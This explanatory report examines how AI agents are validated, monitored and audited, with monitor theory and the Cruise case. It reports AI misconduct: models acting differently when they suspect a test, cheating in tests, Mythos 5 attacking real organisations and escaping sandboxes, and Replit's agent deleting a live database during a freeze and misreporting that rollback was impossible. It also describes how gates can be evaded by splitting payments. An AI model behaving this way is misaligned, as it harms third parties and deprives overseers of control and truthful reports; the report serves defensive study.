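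Some of the answer keys were also wrong. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents looked better calibrated on those 26 because, in the full set, some confident, correct answers were marked as failures under wrong keys. A validator using a faulty key can therefore reject a sound agent as well as pass a bad one.

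### When the facts change during the task

In the $4,800 claim, the facts changed between the decision and the payment, and identical reruns would not reproduce that change. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related problem. An agent working in a simulated office reads a value on a page, and the application then changes the value without announcing it before the agent acts. The original page remains available, so the agent can look again.

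In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment whose location changes after the agent has seen the listing. In the other, it approves an insurance claim after the policy's reimbursement limit has changed. The correct payout is the amount claimed minus the deductible, or the current limit if that is lower. The researchers varied what appeared on the screen just before the agent's final step.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the source | Current value |
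|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

With nothing extra on the screen, Opus 5 failed every clinic booking and got every claim right. It reopened the policy page before approving each claim, but for bookings it followed the link in the reminder only once in 16 runs. The most likely explanation is the wording of the tasks, since the claims instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions included nothing similar. A validator who tested only claims would have concluded that Opus 5 handles changing facts well.

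The samples are small, and each agent ran only once per case under each condition, but the clinic result is solid. Thirteen bookings succeeded with the current value and failed with the reminder, none did the reverse, and the difference remains significant after correction for all the tests in the paper (p = 0.003). Sonnet 5's improvement is not significant after the same correction, and Gemini's was not significant even before it. An agent that scored 0 out of 16 had not been told of an update, so its score does not mean that it ignored one.

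Pre-release testing worked fairly well here. Sixteen simulated bookings were enough to expose a serious fault and identify a remedy, which is to show the current value on the confirmation page. The remedy works only if the designers know in advance which values can go out of date, and if the model notices the new value and acts on it. In one of 16 bookings, the model either missed the new value or did not act on it.

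Such tests are difficult to build. Before running any agent, Kadu and colleagues used scripts to check that each change happened at the right moment, that the task could still be completed and that the grader could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. They then had another AI system produce deliberately corrupted test records. Their grading process caught 25 of the 39 records and accepted 12 as clean, although they dispute some of the verdicts the other system expected.

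### Evaluation awareness

All these experiments assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in real work. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from *evaluation invariance*, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. A model that recognised every test would cause no difficulty if this never changed its behaviour.

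Researchers measure a model's awareness of evaluation in two main ways. They can search its answers and written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This only works while models reason in readable text, which also provides much of the evidence about models that deliberately underperform in tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS. Researchers can also use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity and can detect awareness that the model never writes down.

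Anthropic used readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states to check whether awareness of being tested affected its choices. It released the model in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable is the same underlying model with extra safeguards that allow general release. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

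In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This figure is much higher, but the two percentages measure different things, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without letting that affect its choices. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

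According to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment from its tests without substantial further experiments.

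If a model can tell tests from real work, validators face a form of distribution shift, because every test case has a feature that real cases lack. Suppose an agent passes 10,000 tests but suspects that 9,600 of them are tests. If its behaviour when it suspects a test does not predict its behaviour at work, only the other 400 tests count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%. Adding more tests of the same kind would help very little. It would help more to make the tests harder to distinguish from real work, for example by using realistic data and tool responses.

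An agent's awareness that it is being tested is unlikely to hide a lack of ability, because an agent that cannot calculate a payout correctly will not start doing so when it suspects a test. Awareness is a bigger concern when validators want to know whether an agent will respect a limit that it is able to break. UK AISI has also caught models trying to cheat in tests of ability, so a pass may not show the skill that the testers had in mind.

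Suspicion does not always make a model behave better, as an incident in July 2026 shows. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet, and that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

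Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. An agent can therefore do real harm while mistakenly believing that it is being tested. This belief does not fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be hurt. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

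Mythos 5 did not behave consistently when given the same challenge 43 times. It stayed within bounds in 34 runs and went out of bounds in nine. At that rate, a validator who ran the challenge once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who ran it five times would still have had a 31% chance. A clean result would be very unlikely over 43 runs, so repeating a test helps validation detect such behavior.

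### What a rate of 3.1% can establish

Anthropic's later models did much better in a related test that used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Kovacs (2026) also reports the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

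The test is good at ranking models that differ this much. A few dozen scenarios per model would normally be enough to distinguish 39% from 3.1%, and a company choosing between the two has a strong reason to prefer the later model. But testers would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%.

Evaluation awareness makes even the large difference hard to interpret. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 43% of scenarios, its rate in the rest would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. If it suspected one in 96%, its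 rate in the rest would be 78%, well above 39%. These rates are not estimates, because the 43% and 96% come from other tests and suspicion may have little effect on this behaviour. But they lead to such different conclusions that cheema's request to measure the effect directly seems well founded.

Even if awareness of being tested had no effect, the rate in ordinary use would probably differ from 3.1%, because the testers deliberately weakened the sandbox. A secure sandbox should block most such attempts, and a company's own tasks may give agents more or less reason to make them.

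Knowing the rate is also not enough to identify the next bad action. In 1,000 scenarios like those in the test, Mythos 5.2 would probably step out of bounds in about 31. Someone who knew only the rate would have to assign every scenario the same 3.1% risk. They could let all 1,000 proceed and accept the 31 bad ones, or stop all 1,000 and block 969 harmless ones. The rate is even less useful for judging single actions, because each scenario may contain dozens of them, most of them harmless even in the 31 bad scenarios. To do better, they would need information about the action itself, such as whether the credential the agent is about to use belongs to a system outside the sandbox.

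## What investigations after the event can reconstruct

An auditor can examine the action itself, which validators could not do before deployment. Ideally, the record shows what the agent had read, which credential it used and who had approved the step. How much the auditor can establish depends on what the system saved at the time and, for some questions, on whether anyone can still run the same model.

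### What a defensible finding needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit finding as a list of five entries, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ): the action, its context, the verdict (complied or violated), the responsible party and the guarantee that protects the record. Each entry requires its own kind of evidence. The table applies the five conditions to the $4,800 claim.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the record must contain |
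|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The payment, with its amount, payee and time |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The approval, the revised estimate and any retries, in order |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The rule in force and the estimate at the time of payment |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Which agent approved, which program paid, and who authorised each |
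| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

Logs often lack the context needed to interpret an agent's actions. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to email a customer's details, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person to approve the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether it was a routine message or a successful attempt to get round the check. A log can also record that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the result, so the auditor cannot tell what the agent looked for or found.

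A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a value that none of the relevant log entries contains, compliance is "undecidable" however many events the system has logged. Suppose the insurer's payment log stores the approved amount but not the estimate at the time of payment. Even with a million entries, an auditor could not tell from the log whether any of those payments needed senior review. Nian and colleagues admit that the proof is almost trivial, but the result is useful to designers, who can go through the rules and list the fields an auditor would need to check each one.

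This works for rules that a program can evaluate, such as "this tool requires prior approval", but not for rules that require judgment, such as a ban on disclosing anything that might identify a customer. Even a complete record also cannot settle which rule should apply. Vadlamani and colleagues explain that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute drew opposite conclusions from the same data because one compared false positive rates and the other relied on calibration.

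The paper rates log integrity on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, someone can alter an entry without leaving a trace. Level 1 logs only allow additions. At level 2, each entry includes a hash (a short code computed from the contents) of the previous entry, so an entry that is altered later no longer matches its hash. Level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can verify. Even at level 3, an entry can be false, because an agent can write a false explanation into the log and the signature will still be valid.

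### How close current systems come

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of measurements, all from tools they built. A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They treat these flaws as indirect evidence that the projects would not produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but nobody tried to audit the projects, and several of them are research code.

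The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs, applies a set of rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls, which is little compared with the 1 to 30 seconds the model typically takes to respond. The record identifies the program that made the call but not the whole chain of agents and people behind it.

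Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the claims agent, which takes 50,000 actions a day, would trigger 600 false alarms daily. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, blocking all 48 would only show that the miss rate is below about 6%.

The third tool helps when logs are missing. It plants faint statistical patterns in each agent's word choices, so that an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for rival methods. The method can suggest which agent wrote a passage, but it can't show whether an action complied with policy. Nian and colleagues have not yet done a complete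 audit of a deployed system using all five conditions.

### Replaying a decision

If the log lacks detail, an auditor may want to rerun the agent on the same input. Rerunning an ordinary program often shows what happened, but a language model can give a different answer the second time, even at temperature zero.

Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, analysed a small experiment in which four models each approved or declined 50 cases, three times per case, at temperature zero. The decision varied in only 4 of the 200 model-case pairs, so a replay of a short yes-or-no decision would usually match the original. But three runs provide little evidence about any particular case. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that even after thirty identical answers, the upper limit on the rate of differing answers is about 11%, and that lowering it below 2.4% takes 157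 identical answers.

Replay is less dependable for long tasks. Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in only nine of its 43 runs on the UK AISI challenge, so an investigator who replayed one of those nine would probably have seen the model behave acceptably. The tool calls had already recorded the original misconduct, so the replay would only help to estimate how often it occurs.

An auditor must also restore the facts as they stood when the agent acted. If the auditor reruns the claims agent on today's file, which includes a $7,200 estimate, the agent will send the claim for senior review, and its original approval will look inexplicable. Ku and Siddiqui therefore want any system that authorises an action to save the model version, instructions, policy version, evidence and tool permissions at that moment.

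Some disputes depend on something no log records, such as whether the insurer's agent would have approved the same claim from a different postcode. To test this, an auditor runs the same model on both versions of the claim and compares the results. Ku and Siddiqui would accept a difference only if it exceeds both chance variation and a practical threshold, and if the auditor fixed the procedure before looking at the results. If the test can't distinguish the effect from chance, they would call it inconclusive, since a small test can easily miss a real effect.

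### Reasons that an agent gives

Agents usually produce an explanation along with a decision, but it may not be a reliable record of why they acted. In the data that Ku and Siddiqui analysed, the wording of the explanation changed between runs in 40 of 100 combinations for the two Llama models and 24 of 100 for the two GPT-OSS models. The decision stayed the same in 38 of the 40 and 22 of the 24. Two differently worded explanations may mean the same thing, so the figures show that the wording is unstable but don't establish that the explanations are false.

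A better test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Järviniemi and colleagues came close to this when they reran Mythos 5, and showed that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation did not fully explain its attacks. An investigator who accepted that belief as the cause would probably have recommended telling the agent more clearly that its surroundings were real, which might not have stopped the attacks.

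Ku and Siddiqui recommend storing what a language model writes about its own decision as an assertion by the model, separately from codes that fixed programs produce. If a payment program compares $7,200 with a limit of $5,000 and returns "over limit", the code comes from the comparison that caused the refusal. The model's text has no such guaranteed connection to the cause of its decision.

### Models that have gone out of service

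Replays and tests of stated reasons both require the original model. Ku and Siddiqui examined 22 model retirements at three providers and found a median of about 16 months between release and retirement, with 17 of the models lasting less than two years. The sample is small and incomplete, and "retirement" means only that a provider has stopped offering the model on a particular service. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left Anthropic's own services in February 2026 but remained on Google Cloud for longer. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep a copy. But a customer of a hosted model may face a legal dispute that continues after the model is retired. The legal duties to keep records, which a later section covers, do not generally include keeping the model available.

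Using the successor instead can seriously mislead an auditor. The hosting company Groq recommended GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama approved 23 of the 50 test cases, and GPT-OSS declined 18 of those 23. An auditor who relied on the replacement would have concluded that most of the original approvals were anomalies. Ku and Siddiqui made this comparison after the experiment ended, and the two models had run with different settings, so some of the disagreement may not come from the models.

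An organisation can therefore preserve three different things, which support different findings.

| What survives | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An intact record | Nobody has altered the log | Whether its entries are true or complete |
| A reconstructable decision | Which facts, rules and model version the system used, and whether the action complied | What the agent would have done on other facts |
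| A model that can still be questioned | How it responds when the facts change | Which of its possible answers it gave on the day, unless the log shows it |

For the $4,800 claim, investigators only need to reconstruct the decision, because the dates in the file explain the error. They are more likely to need the model itself when investigating an allegation of discrimination.

### The Cruise collision

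Two well-known cases show how much investigations depend on the quality of the record. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver's Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. A filing by Cruise (2024) to California's utilities regulator contains two reports on the crash. In one, the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's behaviour. In the other, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials.

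Exponent's engineers reviewed the recorded perception and planning data frame by frame. The table combines their timings with the arrival of Cruise's remote staff, which *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) added from the other report.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, when the taxi is 21.5 feet from where it will hit her |
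| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull forward |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the taxi is moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The software inferred the location of the impact from the objects it had been tracking. The laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car. This led the car to pull over into the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not accept the car's position because its map mislabelled the lane's edge. A camera on the left showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout.

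Exponent could reconstruct this without relying on an explanation written afterwards because the logs contained the values the software had used, such as the location of the impact and the map label. However, Exponent relied on Cruise for the data and could not guarantee that they were complete. The software also used a deep-learning model to forecast where people would move, and a log of those forecasts does not explain why the model made them.

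Neither report establishes what Cruise had tested, since both exclude the company's wider safety processes. Cruise said that its cars had driven more than five million miles before the crash without injuring a pedestrian. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet has a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision, so road testing would probably have missed the fault. Simulation might have found it. Cruise ran extensive simulations of comparable circumstances in the three weeks after the crash, and it could presumably have run some of them earlier if someone had listed a person lying under the car as a hazard. Koopman reports that staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical".

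Exponent and Koopman agree on the facts of the car's first impact with the pedestrian but disagree on whether the car could have avoided it. Exponent calculated that to avoid it, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane. It concluded that the impact may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman uses the same figure to argue that the car could have stopped in time. He adds that the car had accelerated for the whole 2.6 seconds she was crossing its lane earlier, and that it failed to treat the Nissan hitting her as a warning.

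The second movement is much less disputed. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would not have continued without investigating, and Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. The car waited only a twentieth of a second, and the staff connected within five seconds of the impact. A short wait would probably have been enough for them to see the problem, since one operator recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood.

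An automatic check could also have worked, but only if it did not rely on the mistaken finding of a side impact. A simpler rule would have been to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person. The software could have applied this rule, because it already classed every object other than a vehicle as a possible person when choosing how to respond to a collision. Cruise states that its updated software would have kept the car stationary. A stopped car can be a hazard too, and Cruise had already come into conflict with the city over taxis that blocked traffic and emergency crews. But this car had already stopped in the outermost lane, so staying there would have done little harm.

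The conduct of Cruise's staff was harder to reconstruct than the car's. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but a forensic review could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nor could it determine who had looked at photographs of the scene, because the database recorded only who had opened the database. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) points out that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

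### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything.

Much of what made the story famous is the agent's own account. It called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked", according to SFist (2025), which cites Lemkin's screenshots. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin's question to the agent: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question included the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze as premises. A language model is likely to accept such premises and offer a plausible motive, so its answer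 is poor evidence that anything like panic occurred.

| Part of the account | Source | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin and the agent | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| A code freeze was in force | Lemkin | Masad acknowledged the complaint about the freeze |
| The agent "panicked" | The agent | Only its own words |
| A rollback would not work | The agent | False, because Lemkin recovered the data |

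The agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, which was the easiest point to check. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and The Stack reports that Replit's documentation already said a rollback also reverses changes to the database. Even so, the OECD's AI-generated entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". The AI Incident Database's page *SaaStr* is more careful and describes the deletion as having "reportedly" happened.

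Masad promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened, according to Dhaka Stream. The best evidence would be timestamped records of the commands the agent issued, the permissions it held and the instructions it had received. With those records, an investigator would not need to ask the agent why it had acted.

The deletion itself caused the harm. A simple check could have prevented it by refusing destructive commands to the live database during a freeze, or by holding them until Lemkin confirmed them. Lemkin had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, but no separate program enforced this instruction, so it depended on the model following it.

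Competent validation would probably have prevented the deletion too. An agent working on a development project had permission to delete live data, and an engineer could have discovered this by inspecting the access settings, without predicting how the model would behave. Replit's remedies included automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases prevents the agent from deleting live data, so there is no need to judge each attempt. The case therefore only weakly supports the strong claim, which requires harmful actions that good validation was unlikely to prevent. The dragging in San Francisco is better evidence, although a broader list of hazards might have been enough to prevent that too.

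### Harm that can and cannot be undone

Investigations can do things that a check before the action cannot. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the US Attorney's Office for Northern California describes how Cruise accepted responsibility for a crash report that omitted the dragging of a pedestrian. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. No check on the car's movements could have exposed the omission, because it happened in an office the next day. The technical investigation also led to a recall of 950 software systems, which extended the correction from one crash to the whole fleet. Rules for pre-action checks often have to come from such investigations, because someone has to discover that a car should stay still after this kind of collision before anyone can program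 it to.

How much an organisation can rely on audit depends largely on whether it can undo the harm. Lemkin got his data back, and Replit offered him a refund. An insurer can correct an underpayment with interest. Compensation can help an injured pedestrian but cannot reverse her injuries, and an organisation cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential email once the recipient has read it.

The same action can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another. Deleting a database is a disaster without a backup, but only a nuisance if one was made an hour earlier. A mistaken payment is easy to recall before it settles, but may be impossible to recover from a fraudster a week later. An audit can limit reversible harm only if it finds the error while repair is still possible. Comparing payments with current estimates every day might do that for the $4,800 claim, but reviewing 2% of files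 several months later probably would not. Losses can also build up faster than staff can diagnose them, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital (covered in a later section).

Organisations can therefore reduce the need for pre-action checks by making more actions reversible, for example by keeping backups, delaying large payments or holding deleted records for a month before erasing them. They can then concentrate the checks on the actions that remain irreversible. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% suggests that these may be a small share of what agents do, although Claude judged which calls in the data were irreversible. Replit's agent was wrong about whether its own deletion could be undone, which is a reason not to leave that judgment to the agent that is about to act. A program that confirms that a recent backup exists and that staff have successfully restored data from it would be a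 sounder basis for allowing a deletion.

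## What a check before the action can and cannot guarantee

A pre-action check might, for example, confirm that a recent backup exists before allowing a deletion. Unlike an average over past deletions, it assesses one particular deletion. The check is useful only if the agent cannot delete anything by another route and the program has the right facts. Computer scientists have worked on both problems since the 1970s, mostly for ordinary software, and much of their theory also applies to agents.

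### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, although any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a *reference monitor*. This mechanism compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

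- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every attempt passes through it.
- It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell system of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that protection whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The whole operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Teams hired to break into the system had succeeded several times. Anderson added that a failed break-in would have left the system's security unknown.

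*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same mechanism for an agent's tool calls. The monitor suspends each call and determines what state it would lead to. If that state would violate the policy, the monitor discards the call and sends the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else. Otherwise the call goes ahead and the monitor updates its record.

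Under these requirements, the claims agent must not hold the bank credentials or be able to edit the $5,000 limit. The check should also be short and simple. A second language model that assesses each payment request may be useful, but it fails Anderson's third requirement because nobody can analyse it completely.

A monitor that sees every action can enforce a rule reliably only if it can tell what each action is. A rule in *Tether* (2026) forbids an agent to upload a file that it copied from a listed server and has not rewritten since. The monitor can track each file if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying. But if the agent uses a general command line, every action reaches the monitor as a line of text, and the rule can only approximate what its author meant. Designers can therefore make a check much stronger by giving the agent narrower tools.

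### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only rules of the form "this never happens" if all it can do is observe a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Computer scientists call these rules *safety properties*. One such rule is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state where it allows everything. The first file read moves it to a second state, where it halts the program at any attempt to send.

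The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The monitor observes a single run of the program, so the rule must be one that each run keeps or breaks by itself.
2. The monitor has no information about later steps. If the run so far would break the rule, the monitor must stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because that step may never come.
3. The monitor must act after a finite number of steps, so every breach has to show up at a definite point.

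Only safety properties meet all three conditions. The first condition excludes some rules that matter to an insurer, such as treating similar claims alike in different postcodes, because a breach appears only when someone compares many claims. The third excludes *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. "The insurer eventually pays every valid claim" is a liveness property, since on any given day the insurer could still pay tomorrow. In Schneider's example, a seller who has been paid may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but a seller who stops work altogether also complies.

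Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because any breach then happens at a definite moment. A monitor still cannot enforce it, because a check can block wrong payments but cannot make the agent issue the right ones. If the insurer must pay within 30 days, halting the agent on day 30 does not keep the deadline from passing.

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can halt a program, suppress a single action or insert a new one. They called a monitor that can both suppress and insert actions an edit automaton. They required that every resulting run obey the rule, and that runs which already obeyed it keep their meaning. Without the second requirement, a monitor that blocked everything would count as a success. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same researchers proved that edit automata can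 enforce every safety property, except a degenerate one that every possible run violates, and some liveness properties as well.

An edit automaton gets its extra power from holding actions back. Suppose the rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then release both. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a gate cannot enforce this rule if it must allow or block each irreversible tool call when the agent proposes it. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to confirm. Holding the payment would not work for many agents anyway, because they need the bank's reply before they can take the next step. An insurer that wants both actions would do better to build one tool that pays and confirms together.

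### A $9,000 payment in two halves

Ray also identifies the rules such a gate can enforce perfectly, stopping every breach and never blocking an action that complies. These are the safety properties for which the gate has both enough memory to recognise a breach and correct answers to every factual question in the rule.

The claims agent shows why a gate needs to remember earlier actions. If the agent owes a claimant $9,000 and sends two payments of $4,500, a gate that compares each payment with the $5,000 limit will allow both. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) describes the general problem that an agent can look harmless at each step while the steps add up to something unacceptable. The agent may have split the payment for some ordinary reason, not to evade the limit.

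The gate can prevent this by keeping a running total. Ray's version keeps one for each recipient and day, and allows a payment only if the new total stays within the cap. The second payment would bring the total to $9,000, so the gate blocks it. The agent could still get past this rule by paying the second half after midnight or into another account. Keeping the total by claim number prevents both, but it also flags a claimant who is properly owed $4,500 for repairs and $4,500 for a hotel. The gate should therefore send such cases to a reviewer instead of refusing them. It must also process payments on the same claim one at a time, because it could otherwise check two simultaneous requests against a total of zero and allow both.

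More elaborate rules are harder to check for mistakes. Ray proves that if a rule language allows two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether the rules would ever block anything. A program can do this if the counters only rise and the rules never compare one counter with another. An insurer that wants to confirm that its rules can block something therefore has a reason to keep the language simple.

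### Rules that depend on a judgement

Some rules depend on questions that no simple program can answer. One of Ray's examples forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can look up the recipient, but recognising personal information in free text takes a judge, usually a language model, that scores each message. Messages that score above a threshold are blocked, so lowering the threshold misses fewer breaches but blocks more harmless messages. The information available to the judge limits how good this trade-off can be, and combining several judges that use the same information cannot overcome that limit.

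Small miss rates accumulate over a chain of actions. If the judge misses 5% of breaches, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Conformal methods can set the threshold to keep the overall risk below a target, but the guarantee holds only on average and requires many examples. Keeping the risk below 5% over ten steps means allowing a miss rate of 0.5% per step. For that target, with fewer than 199 known breaches to calibrate on, the method can certify only a threshold that blocks every action.

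Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them and that the judge scores equally well. After a block, one system stops and the other proposes a new violation. No one can tell them apart from recordings of unblocked runs. An insurer might find that its gate stops every $9,000 payment in old files, and learn only in live use that the agent responds by sending two payments of $4,500.

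### Runtime assurance and the safe fallback

A monitor that can only refuse actions does not determine what the system should do instead. Runtime assurance adds a trusted fallback. Control engineers developed its best-known form, the Simplex design, in the 1990s. In this design, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor tracks the system's state, and a switching rule determines when a simple, verified controller takes over.

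The switch has to happen while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a driverless car has a top speed of 10 metres per second and its fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. At top speed, it needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car can travel a metre between checks, so the rule must apply the brakes once an obstacle is less than 11 metres away. The car will then stop short of any stationary obstacle that the monitor detects in time, however badly the complex controller drives. This design is attractive for AI because engineers need to verify only the monitor, the rule and the brakes.

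The fallback must be safe in every situation where the rule might trigger it, unlike the pull-over manoeuvre in which Cruise's taxi dragged the pedestrian. For office agents, the usual fallback is to do nothing. Ray's theorem treats a blocked action as having no effect outside the system, which makes blocking safe by definition, and leaves delays and retries to a separate model. This is reasonable for most emails but wrong for a payment to a family that has lost its home or a drug that a patient needs tonight, because withholding either does harm.

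In such cases the designers have to compare two losses. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and D the loss from holding up a right one. Holding the action is better when

pL > (1 − p)D.

If a wrong payment costs $2,000 and a needless delay costs $50, the gate should hold any payment with more than about a 2.4% chance of being wrong. If delay does as much harm as error, it should hold an action only when that chance exceeds 50%. Ray's rule for a sequence of actions adds a term for later harm from blocking an action, such as a patient's decline. The formula is easy to apply once someone knows the chance that a particular action is wrong, but test results provide only average error rates.

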